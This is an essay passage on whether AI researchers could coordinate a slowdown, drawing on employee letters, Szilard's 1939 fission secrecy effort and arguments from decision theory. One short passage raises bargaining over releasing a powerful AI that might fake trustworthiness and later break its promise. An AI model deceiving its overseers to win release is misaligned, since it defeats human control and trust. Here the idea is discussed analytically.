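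If everyone in Trask's count had stopped work for three months and nobody had covered for them, the delay to AI progress would have been about a day and a half, based on the earlier estimate of how departures slow it. If they were five times as productive as average, the delay would have been about a week. A walkout this size would therefore matter mostly for the attention it attracted.

The signatures don't show how many people would walk out, because signing required so little agreement. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he doesn't believe the current pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Others went much further, including Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, who called building things smarter than humans without knowing how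 to control them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". By a generous count, about ten of the 70 comments published on the first day favor an actual slowdown.

Nate Soares wished the signatories had said that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with him on the substance but thought that many fewer people would have signed the letter if it had used the word "stop".

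In an online discussion in 2025, one participant wanted safety researchers at AI companies to say publicly that they would rather everyone stopped, including their own employer. A DeepMind researcher replied that it would be "pretty shocking" if more than 50 employees did, out of thousands. More than 1,000 people signed the July letter, but it was a much weaker statement and didn't test the prediction, since signers didn't have to say that they wanted anyone to stop. The DeepMind researcher signed it too, which was consistent, because a person can think a global ban is politically hopeless and still want governments to have a way to slow AI down.

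The same researcher had worried that outspoken safety staff would look like troublemakers to senior managers. Signing the letter was much safer, because chief scientists had signed it and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories in the copy that akrolsmir saved on the first day withheld their names. If nearly a quarter wanted anonymity even for this letter, the proposer of the walkout was right to worry about retaliation. Still, signatories have become bolder, or at least more numerous, since 2024, when, according to The Hill, just 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter against confidentiality agreements that kept them from voicing concerns. Six of the 13 were anonymous.

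A letter can also prepare the way for a pledge by showing employees what people at rival companies think. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. In a stag hunt, this could be enough to change what people do. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a letter about military AI in which staff at the two companies used the same idea. They accused the US government of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

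Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) presents the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma. Common knowledge helps companies less in that situation, and the tools that the signatories requested would matter more.

One of Mowshowitz's readers doubted that the government would listen, and thought that employee letters work when they put pressure on management. The reader cited OpenAI in November 2023, when nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Altman, whom it had just fired. The board gave in within days. The threat was credible because so many people made it and because Microsoft had offered them jobs. An engineer who quits to slow AI down has no similar offer from a company that shares her aim.

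### Physicists and the chain reaction in 1939

Researchers tried to hold back together long before anyone worried about AI. In early 1939 physicists had just learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the chain reaction might power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, feared that German scientists would build one. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a strong research group in Paris, and suggested that physicists might keep results on chain reactions out of the journals.

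In March, physicists in Paris and at Columbia University in New York both found the extra neutrons. Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski published at once. Szilard still hoped to keep secret the next and more important result, the number of neutrons each split releases. Enrico Fermi, also at Columbia, disliked secrecy but agreed to it, and the Columbia physicists asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing their papers. Victor Weisskopf and Eugene Wigner, two other émigrés, wrote to colleagues abroad, and Patrick Blackett in Britain was willing to help.

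The Paris group refused. Joliot-Curie answered in early April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported on related work. Szilard had promised in February to cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy, but for weeks no cable came. The French physicists also believed in open science, wanted credit for the discovery and had little reason to trust that every other laboratory would keep quiet. They published their estimate on 22 April. By then the Columbia group had given up on secrecy and released its own papers. Within days of the French article, two German physicists wrote to their country's war ministry about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

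Szilard asked for far less than a walkout. He wanted a few groups of physicists, most of whom feared the same government, to delay some papers while they continued their research. A single refusal still ended the attempt, and it would also end a pledge that every company has to join.

Secrecy held from 1940, when Britain and France were already at war with Germany. After France fell in June, Halban and Kowarski escaped to Britain. That month two Americans published the discovery of a new element made from uranium, and British scientists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, then organized a committee to review papers on fission before American journals printed them. The committee could ask authors to wait, and a journal could record when it had received a paper so that its author would still get credit later. This system let editors stop a paper even if its author wanted to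 publish. The government soon took over funding the research and made it an official secret.

The physicists who kept quiet about fission were still working as fast as they could on the bomb. They were withholding help from a rival, which is easier to agree on than stopping. Even their silence had a harmful effect they hadn't foreseen. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer printed papers on fission, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb too.

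## How decision theory could support restraint without an agreement

Szilard had to write to other physicists and persuade them to keep quiet, and his plan failed when one group refused. Decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, suggests people might be able to hold back together without asking each other. If they reason alike, each has some grounds to expect the others to decide as she does. Decision theorists call this cooperation "acausal", which here means only that nobody influences or communicates with anybody else.

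### Two copies of the same person

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, imagine a prisoner's dilemma between a woman, here called Nora, and her psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms and know that they reason exactly alike. In effect, each can either send the other $1 million (cooperate) or take $1,000 for herself (defect). The table gives Nora's payoffs. The dollars stand for how much she values each outcome, and she doesn't care what her twin gets.

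| | Her copy cooperates | Her copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Nora cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Nora defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory, Nora should choose the act that will cause the best results. Since she can't affect what her copy does, she treats the chance that it cooperates as a fixed number, q. If she cooperates, she expects 1,000,000q dollars. If she defects, she expects 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000 dollars. Defecting is better by $1,000 whatever q is, so she defects. Her copy reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. The same argument applies to every prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is always the dominant strategy (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*).

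Evidential decision theory tells her to choose the act that she would be happiest to learn she had chosen. If she learned that she had cooperated, she would conclude that her copy had too, and she would expect $1 million. If she learned that she had defected, she would expect only $1,000, so she cooperates.

The copy can be imperfect. Suppose the two make the same choice with probability r. Nora then expects 1,000,000r if she cooperates and 1,001,000(1 − r) + 1,000r if she defects, so cooperating is better when r is above 0.5005. The threshold is this low because mutual cooperation is worth a thousand times as much as mutual defection. If mutual cooperation were worth far less, the two would have to be much more alike.

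Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, Nora treats her decision as the output of a procedure and asks which output would have the best results. They compare her and her copy to two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly, they give the same answer. When Nora imagines cooperating, she has to imagine her copy cooperating too. She gets $1 million if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, so she cooperates.

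### From two people to a thousand

Suppose that 1,000 anglers share a lake that is running out of fish. An angler who stays ashore for the season gives up 1 unit of enjoyment, but the fish she leaves behind are worth 0.01 units to every angler, including her. If everybody stayed ashore, each would gain 10 units and give up 1, whereas an angler who stayed ashore alone would have a net loss of 0.99.

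More generally, each person who abstains pays a cost c and gives a benefit b to everyone in a group of N. Let Δ be how much more likely another person is to abstain if I abstain than if I don't. A causal reasoner counts only the benefit that her own abstention brings her, so she abstains only if b > c. An evidential reasoner also notes that, if she abstains, she should expect (N − 1)Δ more of the others to abstain, and each of them is worth b to her. She abstains if

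b[1 + (N − 1)Δ] > c

For the anglers, 0.01 × (1 + 999Δ) must therefore be more than 1, so Δ must be more than 99/999, or about 0.10. If an angler expects 20% of the others to stay ashore when she fishes, she would have to expect at least 30% to do so when she stays ashore.

In a large group, this threshold is roughly what a person gives up by abstaining divided by what each person would gain if everyone abstained. A bigger group therefore lowers it only if each abstention still helps each of the others as much. With 10,000 anglers and the same benefit of 0.01, the threshold falls to about 0.01. But if the lake is also ten times the size, one angler's restraint might help each of the others only a tenth as much, and the threshold would stay at 0.10.

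Under functional decision theory, an angler counts only the other anglers who decide by the same procedure as she does. If there are k of them, she should stay ashore when b(1 + k) > c, which requires k to be at least 100. She ignores the rest, even if their choices tend to match hers for some other reason.

Suppose, for example, that an infection is going around the lake and makes people lethargic before they notice any symptoms. An angler who decides to stay ashore then has some evidence that she and others are infected, and that the others will stay ashore too. A simple evidential calculation includes this correlation in Δ. Functional decision theory leaves it out, because the infection would have spread just as far if her reasoning had led her to go fishing.

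This is a milder version of an old problem for evidential decision theory. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. Evidential decision theory seems to imply that people shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though abstaining wouldn't protect them. Its defenders reply that once a woman has noticed her craving for a cigarette, she already has that evidence, and smoking adds nothing to it. Similarly, an angler who has noticed that she feels lethargic would learn nothing more about the infection by staying ashore.

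*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes a case that this reply doesn't cover. A homeowner has heard a rumor that termites have done $1 million of damage to her house. She gets a letter demanding $1,000 from an honest blackmailer who knows whether the rumor is true and is good at predicting what she will do. He explains that he sent the letter because either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. If she pays, she can infer that her house is sound, so under evidential decision theory she should pay. Under both causal and functional decision theory she should refuse, because paying has no effect on whether she has termites.

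### What people do

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes an experiment he ran in 1983 for his *Scientific American* column. Hofstadter, an AI researcher, wrote to 20 friends and asked each to choose C, for cooperate, or D, for defect, without consulting anyone. He then paired each person's choice with each of the other 19. Two cooperators got $3 each, and two defectors got $1 each. When a defector was paired with a cooperator, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each person would therefore get $57 if all 20 chose C, but $19 if all chose D.

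Hofstadter thought they should all choose C. If reasoning alone can settle the matter, he argued, it must settle it the same way for everyone, just as two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. So either all rational players choose C or all of them choose D, and each is better off if they all choose C. He used the word "superrational" for people who take this into account and expect one another to do so. In his view, the argument would hold even if the others' answers were already in sealed envelopes.

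Fourteen of his friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. The cooperators whose reasons he reports did not use his argument. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather buy the Brooklyn Bridge than sell it. Another friend didn't want a magazine to record him as a defector, and a third tossed a coin.

One defector, Scott Buresh, came close to Hofstadter's argument. He assumed that the others were thinking the same things he was, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and predicted that about a third of them would cooperate. In fact, 30% did. But he then treated his forecast as fixed and calculated that he would earn more by defecting. He had used his own thoughts as evidence about the others, but hadn't treated his final choice as evidence too.

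Hofstadter's friends might still have been right to defect, even by something like his own standard. Suppose a player decides by the same reasoning as m of the others, six more will cooperate for reasons of their own, and the rest will defect. If her group cooperates, she gets 3m + 18 dollars. If it defects, she gets $30 from the six cooperators and $1 from each of the other 13 players, or $43 in all. Cooperating is better only if m is at least 9. Hofstadter says nearly everyone missed his argument, so a player who had thought of it would have had few others in her group.

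Hofstadter's twenty players were all his friends, which makes them a poor sample of people in general, and he later wished his letter had put more emphasis on the players' rationality. The experiment still shows that intelligent people in identical positions can reason differently. When Hofstadter wrote to a married couple, the wife defected and the husband cooperated.

Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician, then invented a game that should have been easier. Twenty people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who pushes the button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anybody does, those who held back get nothing. This is a kind of stag hunt, since nobody has a reason to push if the others won't. Wolf said he would push. Holding back is the better choice only if there is more than a 10% chance that all 19 others hold back. If they decide independently, each must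 be at least about 89% likely to hold back.

Similar reasoning can also undermine restraint. Hofstadter imagined a player who hesitates slightly because one of the others might push the button. She then realizes that if she is hesitating, the others probably are too, which gives her a much better reason to push it. He called this "reverberant doubt" and thought clever people might fall into it faster than slow ones. So when people's choices are correlated, a little doubt can spread through a group even if its members have never communicated.

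Other evidence suggests that people do cooperate more when they are uncertain. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, found that many people in a prisoner's dilemma competed when they knew what their opponent had done, whether the opponent had competed or cooperated, but cooperated when they didn't know. This violates the sure-thing principle, a basic rule of rational choice. Someone who would compete whatever the opponent had done should also compete without knowing.

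Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2013), in *Evidential equilibria*, think that people who are unsure what others will do often treat their own choice as evidence about it. That could explain why players cooperate more when they don't know what their opponent has done. A player who doesn't know can take her own cooperation as a sign that her opponent cooperated too. Once she knows, she can't learn anything more from her own choice, so she may as well compete.

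Shafir and Tversky's less flattering explanation was that people often don't think through what they would do in each case. If they are right, people might cooperate less when given more time or a clearer explanation of the game. If people are instead reasoning evidentially, reminding them how similar their opponents are should make them cooperate more. The finding alone doesn't settle which explanation is right. On either one, people may stop cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma once they learn what the others did, even if the others cooperated. In a stag hunt, learning that the others cooperated would give them a reason to cooperate too.

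### The case for defecting anyway

A causal decision theorist can accept all the numbers in Nora's case and still tell her to defect, because defecting will make her $1,000 richer whatever her copy has done. The theorist agrees that pairs of cooperators end up with more money, but says this is because each is lucky enough to face a cooperator, and that each would have had $1,000 more by defecting.

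The same dispute arises over Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher David Lewis showed has the same structure as the dilemma between copies. An agent can take just a closed box, or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted the agent would take both. Under causal decision theory, the agent should take both, since the contents can't change now. Agents who follow this theory usually leave with $1,000.

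Yet a causal reasoner who heard about the game beforehand would bind herself to take only the closed box, because that would cause the predictor to fill it. Likewise, if Nora knew someone was about to copy her, she would want to become a cooperator first, so that her copy would be one too. Yudkowsky and Soares think a good theory should let her cooperate without binding herself in advance. Causal theorists usually answer that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards a choice, however the agent arrives at it, and that anyone can choose one box.

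Someone who can't decide between the theories could weight each by their confidence in it. If an angler is 50% confident in evidential reasoning and 50% confident in causal reasoning, and averages the values they assign to staying ashore, the correlation counts for half as much. Δ would then have to be about 0.20 instead of 0.10 for staying ashore to be worthwhile. At 10% confidence in evidential reasoning, Δ would have to be 0.99, so the others' choices would have to match hers almost perfectly.

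### Schwarz's criticisms

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains why he thinks the theory is wrong and why he recommended major revisions to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper when he reviewed it for a journal. The journal then rejected the paper. In Schwarz's version of the twin case, two clones under arrest each get 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. He thinks a prisoner who cares only about her own sentence should confess.

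The disagreement is sharper in a case of blackmail. Suppose a man can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and nobody will blackmail him again. Under functional decision theory, he should refuse, because a blackmailer who predicted that would probably have left him alone. Schwarz finds this insane, since the man is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from premises both accept.

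Yudkowsky and Soares often say that people who follow functional decision theory end up better off. Schwarz replies that this depends on how outcomes are compared. People known to refuse blackmail will receive fewer threats, so they may do better over a lifetime. But if we compare two people who have both just received a threat, the one who pays $1 does far better. A defender of the theory, commenting on his essay, answered that this comparison gives too much weight to a situation its followers would rarely face.

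Schwarz also describes a case in which functional decision theory seems to make people worse off over a whole life. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If following it meant not having children, the son would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under the theory he should have children, even though his decision can't undo his birth. The commenter objected that the story needs an endless line of miserable ancestors. Schwarz answered that he had assumed only that father and son would probably decide alike, not that they must.

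His most damaging objection is that the theory is incomplete. If Nora's procedure in fact leads to defection, asking what would happen if it led to cooperation is like asking what would happen if 507 divided by 13 were 49. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including both that her copy would cooperate and that it would defect. Yudkowsky and Soares need a way to work out which results follow from such a supposition, but they don't provide one. Soares and Levinstein concede that a full statement of the theory needs one.

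Schwarz thinks that people can get most of the benefits of cooperation by caring about each other. If each clone minds the other's prison sentence as much as her own, staying silent is better if the other stays silent and no worse if the other confesses. Causal decision theory then recommends silence as long as there is any chance that the other will stay silent. In the anglers' case, caring can have much the same effect as correlation. If an angler values each other angler's enjoyment at a fraction w of her own, staying ashore is worth b[1 + (N − 1)w] to her, the same expression as before with w in place of Δ. She will stay ashore if she cares about each of the others roughly 10% as much as she does about herself, even if her choice gives her no evidence about theirs.

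An observer who saw many anglers staying ashore therefore couldn't tell whether they cared about the others or thought their choices were correlated. Once an angler learns what everyone else has decided, caring about the others still gives them a reason to stay ashore, but evidential reasoning no longer does.

### When two people use the same procedure

Even with a good account of impossible suppositions, functional decision theory would need a criterion for when two people are using the same procedure. Copies obviously are, but no two people are exact copies. William MacAskill, another philosopher who rejects the theory, has illustrated the difficulty with two calculators. They are alike except that one comes from a country where people put a minus sign before positive numbers and leave it off negative ones. Nothing inside the machines seems to settle whether they do the same calculation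 and write the answer differently, or do different calculations.

A defender of the theory replied that it doesn't matter what we call them, because anyone who knows what one calculator shows can work out what the other shows. That is reasonable for calculators, which follow exact rules, but harder to apply to people. Several of Hofstadter's friends defected because defecting pays more whatever the others do. Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematics, also defected, but after much anguish and some thought about Kant. Whether he used the same procedure as the others depends on how much detail the description includes.

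The difficulty matters because k, the number of people who share an angler's procedure, could be anything from 0 to 999. If only exact copies count, k is 0 and she should go fishing. If everyone who compares costs and benefits counts, k may be several hundred and she should stay ashore. Without a rule for deciding who counts, she can't use functional decision theory to choose between them.

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that, under one common formulation of functional decision theory (FDT), two realistic agents who follow it may fail to cooperate even if they are very similar. Each agent has to imagine changing the output of her own decision procedure, and it isn't clear that this would change the output of the other agent's slightly different procedure. The essay supports a version in which each agent asks how probable the other's output is, given her own. This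 restores cooperation between similar agents, but it also makes FDT look more like evidential decision theory, in which similarity can be enough for cooperation.

### Choices that depend on each other

Soares has warned against reading functional decision theory as general advice to be nice. Someone who follows it in a single prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it will defect, because the rock's move is the same whatever she does. She has a reason to cooperate only if the other side's choice depends on hers in the right way. The dependence can be slight if the stakes are high enough. In Newcomb's problem, she should take one box even if the predictor is right only slightly more than half the time. But if the predictor fills the closed box without trying to predict anything, she should take both.

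A choice can depend on someone else's because the two people reason alike, as Nora and her copy do, or because one can predict the other. Prediction is much harder to rely on. Soares considered whether people could bargain with a powerful AI by releasing it only if it would later share what it gained. If they can't tell an AI that would keep its promise from one that would break it, they will treat both the same way, so neither gains anything by keeping the promise. People who bargain with each other have the same problem when anyone can fake trustworthiness.

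For the anglers, this means that Δ depends on the people who could go either way. Suppose that 200 of the other 999 would stay ashore in any case because they dislike the cold, and that 500 would go fishing whatever anyone thought about the fish. The angler learns nothing about those 700 from her own choice. To make up for them, each of the remaining 299 would have to be about 33 percentage points more likely to stay ashore if she does.

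## Whether correlated restraint can work among AI researchers

The angler can learn from her own choice only about people who might choose either option, and the same is true of an engineer who is thinking of leaving an AI company. If the engineer leaves because she fears extinction, her decision is some evidence about what other people will do if they share her fear and are willing to give up as much. It is very little evidence about what a colleague who finds the fear silly will do.

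How many people's choices match a worried researcher's depends on whether competition or indifference explains why AI researchers keep building. If competition does, the people whose choices matter weigh the same danger against the same fear of rivals, so they may well decide alike. But if the explanation is indifference, most of her colleagues aren't weighing those things at all.

### Whose decisions match

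Holden Karnofsky has applied this reasoning to AI. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, the funder Carlsmith later left for Anthropic, and joined Anthropic in 2025. In an interview with Robert Wiblin that July, he described non-causal decision theory as asking what would happen if everyone like him acted as he did. He thought this was a good way to judge something like littering, but he saw "no correlation, or very little correlation" between his leaving the AI race and many others leaving. He argued that too many developers don't believe in the risks, or may not care about them, and would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal as a better chance to win. He compared his position to being in the wilderness with tigers that are trying to kill you, where trying to kill the tigers doesn't count as defecting in a prisoner's dilemma.

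Karnofsky has an interest in this conclusion because his wife is Anthropic's president and a co-founder. He was also speaking a year before the July 2026 letter and Amodei's call to slow down, so he may have underestimated how many people agree with him. He is probably right about most of the workforce, but worried people could still make the same choices as each other.

Here, a worker is responsive if her work makes AI more capable and she would stop if enough people like her did, but not otherwise. Of the four engineers imagined earlier, only Wen might qualify, since Ravi hasn't heard the argument, Maria rejects it and Tom accepts the risk. A safety researcher may be terrified, but she isn't responsive because she has no capabilities work to give up. Someone who will quit regardless of what others do isn't responsive either.

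Responsive workers are probably much rarer than worried ones. About half of the respondents in the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk at 10% or more, but only 9% wanted a much slower pace. About 4% of staff at the three leading companies signed the July letter. The 9% and 4% figures don't measure willingness to leave, but they suggest that 100 responsive workers in a field of 1,000 would be a high estimate.

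Even responsive people may not reason as much alike as Nora and her copy do. In an online discussion, an early investor in Anthropic and someone who had declined to invest disagreed about whether people are ever that similar.

The investor, who is worried about AI, accepted that under functional decision theory it is fair to criticize him for funding AI. His policy was to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on safety, and he noted that two other funders had similar policies. But he thought Anthropic's founders would have raised the money elsewhere.

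The person who had declined didn't think the theory applied. Their best guess was that the group whose choices match a typical human's decision is tiny, little more than copies of that same human in other universes. People differ too much in their attitudes to risk, their ethical beliefs and their trust in each other. The person had declined for more ordinary reasons, such as not wanting to signal approval of Anthropic or become biased in its favor.

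So two worried people who both knew about decision theory had the same opportunity and made opposite choices. Similarly, Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, Coxon left and Carlsmith joined, although all three thought AI could kill everyone. You therefore can't predict much about what someone will do from knowing that they share your fear.

OpenAI's safety staff split in much the same way when nearly half of them left in 2024. Kokotajlo told Fortune that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "individually giving up". Those who left and those who stayed did similar work and had seen the same shift toward products. A staff member who assumed her colleagues would choose as she did would have been wrong about roughly half of them.

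Another participant in the investors' discussion thought that functional decision theory can link only the decisions of people who believe in it. If an engineer quits because of the theory, colleagues who have never heard of it will do whatever they would have done anyway. If this is right, her decision is linked only to those of people who share both her fear and her decision theory, who might be a handful in a field of 1,000. Someone else suggested that a version of the theory that allowed for degrees of similarity would avoid such extreme results, but didn't supply one.

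### One hundred workers out of a thousand

None of these people gave numbers. The calculations below extend their arguments, using the anglers' payoffs and an invented workforce.

Suppose a field has 1,000 workers. Each worker who leaves gives up 1 unit and slows AI by an amount worth 0.01 units to every worker, including her. If only 100 workers are responsive and they all make the same decision, then when one leaves, 100 leave in total. Those departures are worth 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit to her, which equals what she gives up. So even perfect correlation among the responsive workers leaves her indifferent between leaving and staying, and any weaker correlation gives her a reason to stay.

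| Responsive workers, including her | How much likelier each of the others must be to leave if she does |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100 percentage points |
| 200 | about 50 points |
| 500 | about 20 points |
| 1,000 | about 10 points |

If the whole field is responsive, a fairly weak correlation is enough. If only 200 people are, as in the earlier example of worried and unworried workers, each of the others in that group must be 50 percentage points more likely to leave when she does, which is a lot to infer from her own decision.

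The 100 might be unusually productive. If each departure slows AI three times as much as an average one, all 100 departures together are worth 3 units to her, and the others need to be only about 33 percentage points more likely to leave if she does. But companies pay such people more, so people who leave give up more. If she gives up 3 units by leaving instead of 1, she again needs perfect correlation to break even.

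A joint exit would also remove many of the people who press for safety. Suppose each departure makes the field a little more reckless, which takes 0.004 units from every worker. The net benefit of a departure is then 0.006 units, and all 100 are worth 0.6. That is less than she gives up by leaving, so she should stay even if the others would certainly follow her. If the loss is 0.015 units instead, the exit makes every worker half a unit worse off, before counting what the leavers gave up. Correlation is then a reason to stay, because the other departures would add to the harm.

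Karnofsky imagined that everyone in the world who thinks roughly as he does stayed away from AI companies, which amounts to perfect correlation among the worried. He expected only "a slight slowing down" and thought the result would be bad overall, although he would like AI to move more slowly. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he expects the remaining developers to fill the gap eagerly. This objection is stronger than the lack of correlation because it would apply even if all the worried people made the same choice. The earlier estimate, a slowdown of about 2% if 100 average workers out of 1,000 left, is consistent with his view that the slowdown would be slight.

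These calculations apply to a researcher who counts only her own gains and losses. Correlation matters less if she counts everyone's interests equally. If she loses 1 unit by leaving and her departure does 10 units of good in total, she should leave even if nobody follows. If 100 people leave together, the losses and gains are both 100 times as large, so they should still leave.

Correlation changes an impartial person's decision only if the hundredth departure does more or less good than the first. It might do more if a large exodus persuaded Congress to act. It might do less because, by then, fewer colleagues would remain at the company to object to reckless plans.

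### The same reasoning as a motive for building

Worried people also share arguments for building AI. If one founder thinks "I am more careful than my rivals, so I should build", every other worried founder can reason the same way. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic each acted on a version of this argument, and each new company added a competitor.

In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, adding teams made disaster more likely even when the teams were only moderately hostile. But all the teams in that version were equally careful, so it can't show what happens when a founder really is more careful than her rivals.

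Suppose the only AI company is building an AI with a 30% chance of causing doom, and a new founder would build one with a 10% chance. If she enters, each company is equally likely to win, and racing makes both hurry, which adds 3 percentage points to the risk. The overall risk falls from 30% to 23%, so she is right to enter if nobody else does.

Suppose that five founders reason this way and all are right about themselves. The average risk across the six companies is about 13%, but the haste caused by five new competitors adds 15 points, for a total of 28%, which removes nearly all of the benefit. If the five are only slightly more careful than the original company, with a 25% risk each, the total is about 41%, and everyone would have been safer if none of them had entered.

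A founder should therefore ask what would happen if everyone who believed they were unusually careful started an AI company. Many of them would be wrong, and people who reason alike tend to make the same mistakes. A better rule might be to start a company only if no reasonably careful one exists. But founders would judge that for themselves, and Anthropic's founders had just left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders, so they could easily have concluded that OpenAI wasn't careful enough. A stricter rule would require that even people who distrust the founder judge her more careful than the existing companies, but few founders would meet it.

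The history of these companies is only partly a case of correlated decisions, because later founders were reacting to what earlier ones had done. Someone starting a company in 2021 already knew that OpenAI's founders had entered the race, so her own choice gave her no new evidence about theirs. She could still have treated her choice as evidence about what later founders would do.

Similar reasoning can also lead governments to race. David Tan models the race for AGI to explain why the United States and China are accelerating their investment even though both acknowledge that misaligned AGI could cause a global catastrophe. If each reasons that it must not let the other win, their decisions are strongly correlated, and both build.

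### What rule worried employees should want

Like the founder, an employee can ask what rule she would want every worried person in her position to follow. If they all left, AI development would slow a little, but AI companies would lose people who understand the danger.

The best case for a shared policy of staying depends on what worried people can do together. Karnofsky thinks a competitive company can develop safety measures cheap enough for others to copy, push its rivals to behave better by attracting people who want a responsible employer, and gather evidence about what advanced AI can do. One person could do very little of this, so staying could do more good if many people do it.

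In a discussion of a pledge for safety staff, one participant imagined that many worried people had quit years ago. The participant thought the recent accidents with AI agents would then have happened about a year later, at companies that cared much less about safety and disclosed less, and that this would be worse. A year is also a generous estimate of the delay. If only 100 of every 1,000 workers had left and progress had slowed by 2%, the field would have taken about 50 years to fall a year behind.

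But if every worried person should stay, then a worried capabilities engineer should go on making AI more powerful. Following this rule lets her keep her salary, so she may accept it too easily.

The rule could instead depend on a person's job. Suppose that of the 100 worried workers, 60 do capabilities work and 40 do safety work. If the 60 moved to safety teams, progress would slow by about 1.2%, the same as if all 100 had left, because the other 40 weren't doing capabilities work. The companies would also keep all 100 people who might object to something reckless. This is better than everyone leaving or everyone staying, as long as companies allow the transfers and the safety work doesn't itself make AI much more capable. Anthropic's transfer of dozens of engineers in November shows that this is possible, at least when management wants it.

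The OpenAI employee who proposed the pledge has followed roughly this rule for five years, refusing capabilities work and taking on safety projects only if they seem to do more good than harm. The employee did this without making a formal promise or waiting for colleagues to do the same. Acting on a principle like this doesn't require evidence that anyone else will follow.

### Restraint that needs no decision theory

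In Grace's example of eating sand, shared information and self-interest are enough to make people hold back together. Nobody has to think, "If I eat sand, so will people like me," so a causal decision theorist would refuse the sand too.

Building AI is like eating sand only if it is bad for the builder whatever others do. In Grace's safety-or-suicide race, this is true when the chance of doom is above 90%. At lower risks, a well-informed player may still build because she expects a rival to.

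The comparison to eating sand also fits a chief executive better than an employee. A person who eats sand suffers all the harm herself. An average engineer gets her whole salary, but on the earlier assumptions a year of her work changes her own chance of dying by only about two in ten million. She could be convinced that advanced AI would be a disaster and still have a selfish reason to keep her job. A chief executive can change the risk far more, so spreading information might persuade a few executives to stop even if their employees didn't resign.

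Grace's other examples involve pressures that would affect employees too. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even people who find them more beautiful than modern ones, because it would seem strange. Norms about what people may say in public can spread even if few people agree with the reasons for them, because people may be shamed for failing to support a norm as well as for breaking it. If working on AI became embarrassing, Maria and Ravi might leave even though neither fears extinction. Correlated reasoning can't affect them, because it starts from that fear.

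Grace notes that scientists in many countries have also largely avoided cloning people or altering human genes, even though those countries have no explicit deal and doing either might make a country more competitive. This is a better comparison than sand because somebody could expect to gain by abandoning the restraint. But a scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison, so this restraint doesn't rest on private judgement alone.

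### How long restraint would last

Nora and her copy each choose once, in separate rooms, but AI workers choose again every working day and can see that most of their colleagues came in. Once an engineer knows this, her own decision gives her no further evidence about what they chose today. It may still be evidence about what they will choose tomorrow, but their record of working through years of warnings is much better evidence.

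Restraint is also harder to see than work. Nobody notices a graduate who decides not to apply to an AI company, and it is hard to tell whether someone resigned out of fear or because they were tired. A worried engineer in a stag hunt would hold back if she knew enough others were doing so, but she mostly sees the people who keep working.

New workers would weaken the group's influence. Suppose the field doubles to 2,000 people while the number of responsive workers stays at 100. Each worker's share of the work halves, so a departure is worth 0.005 units to her instead of 0.01, and all 100 departures are worth only 0.5. The field would double in about a year if it grew as fast as OpenAI has. The newcomers would also tend to be people unconvinced by the reasons to stay away.

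Companies that lost staff could raise pay to attract them back. If people then gave up 2 units by staying away instead of 1, it would take 200 matching departures instead of 100 to make up for the loss. The people who thought the danger was smallest would probably return first. With fewer people staying away, each of those remaining would have less reason to do so, and some might return too.

The same problem arises among companies. Suppose ten developers could build dangerous AI, and each has a 95% chance of holding back in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 60% for one year and 21% for three. If they always decide alike, it is 95% for one year and 86% for three. Correlation could make restraint much more durable, but only if it linked every developer, including those who think the risk is tiny.

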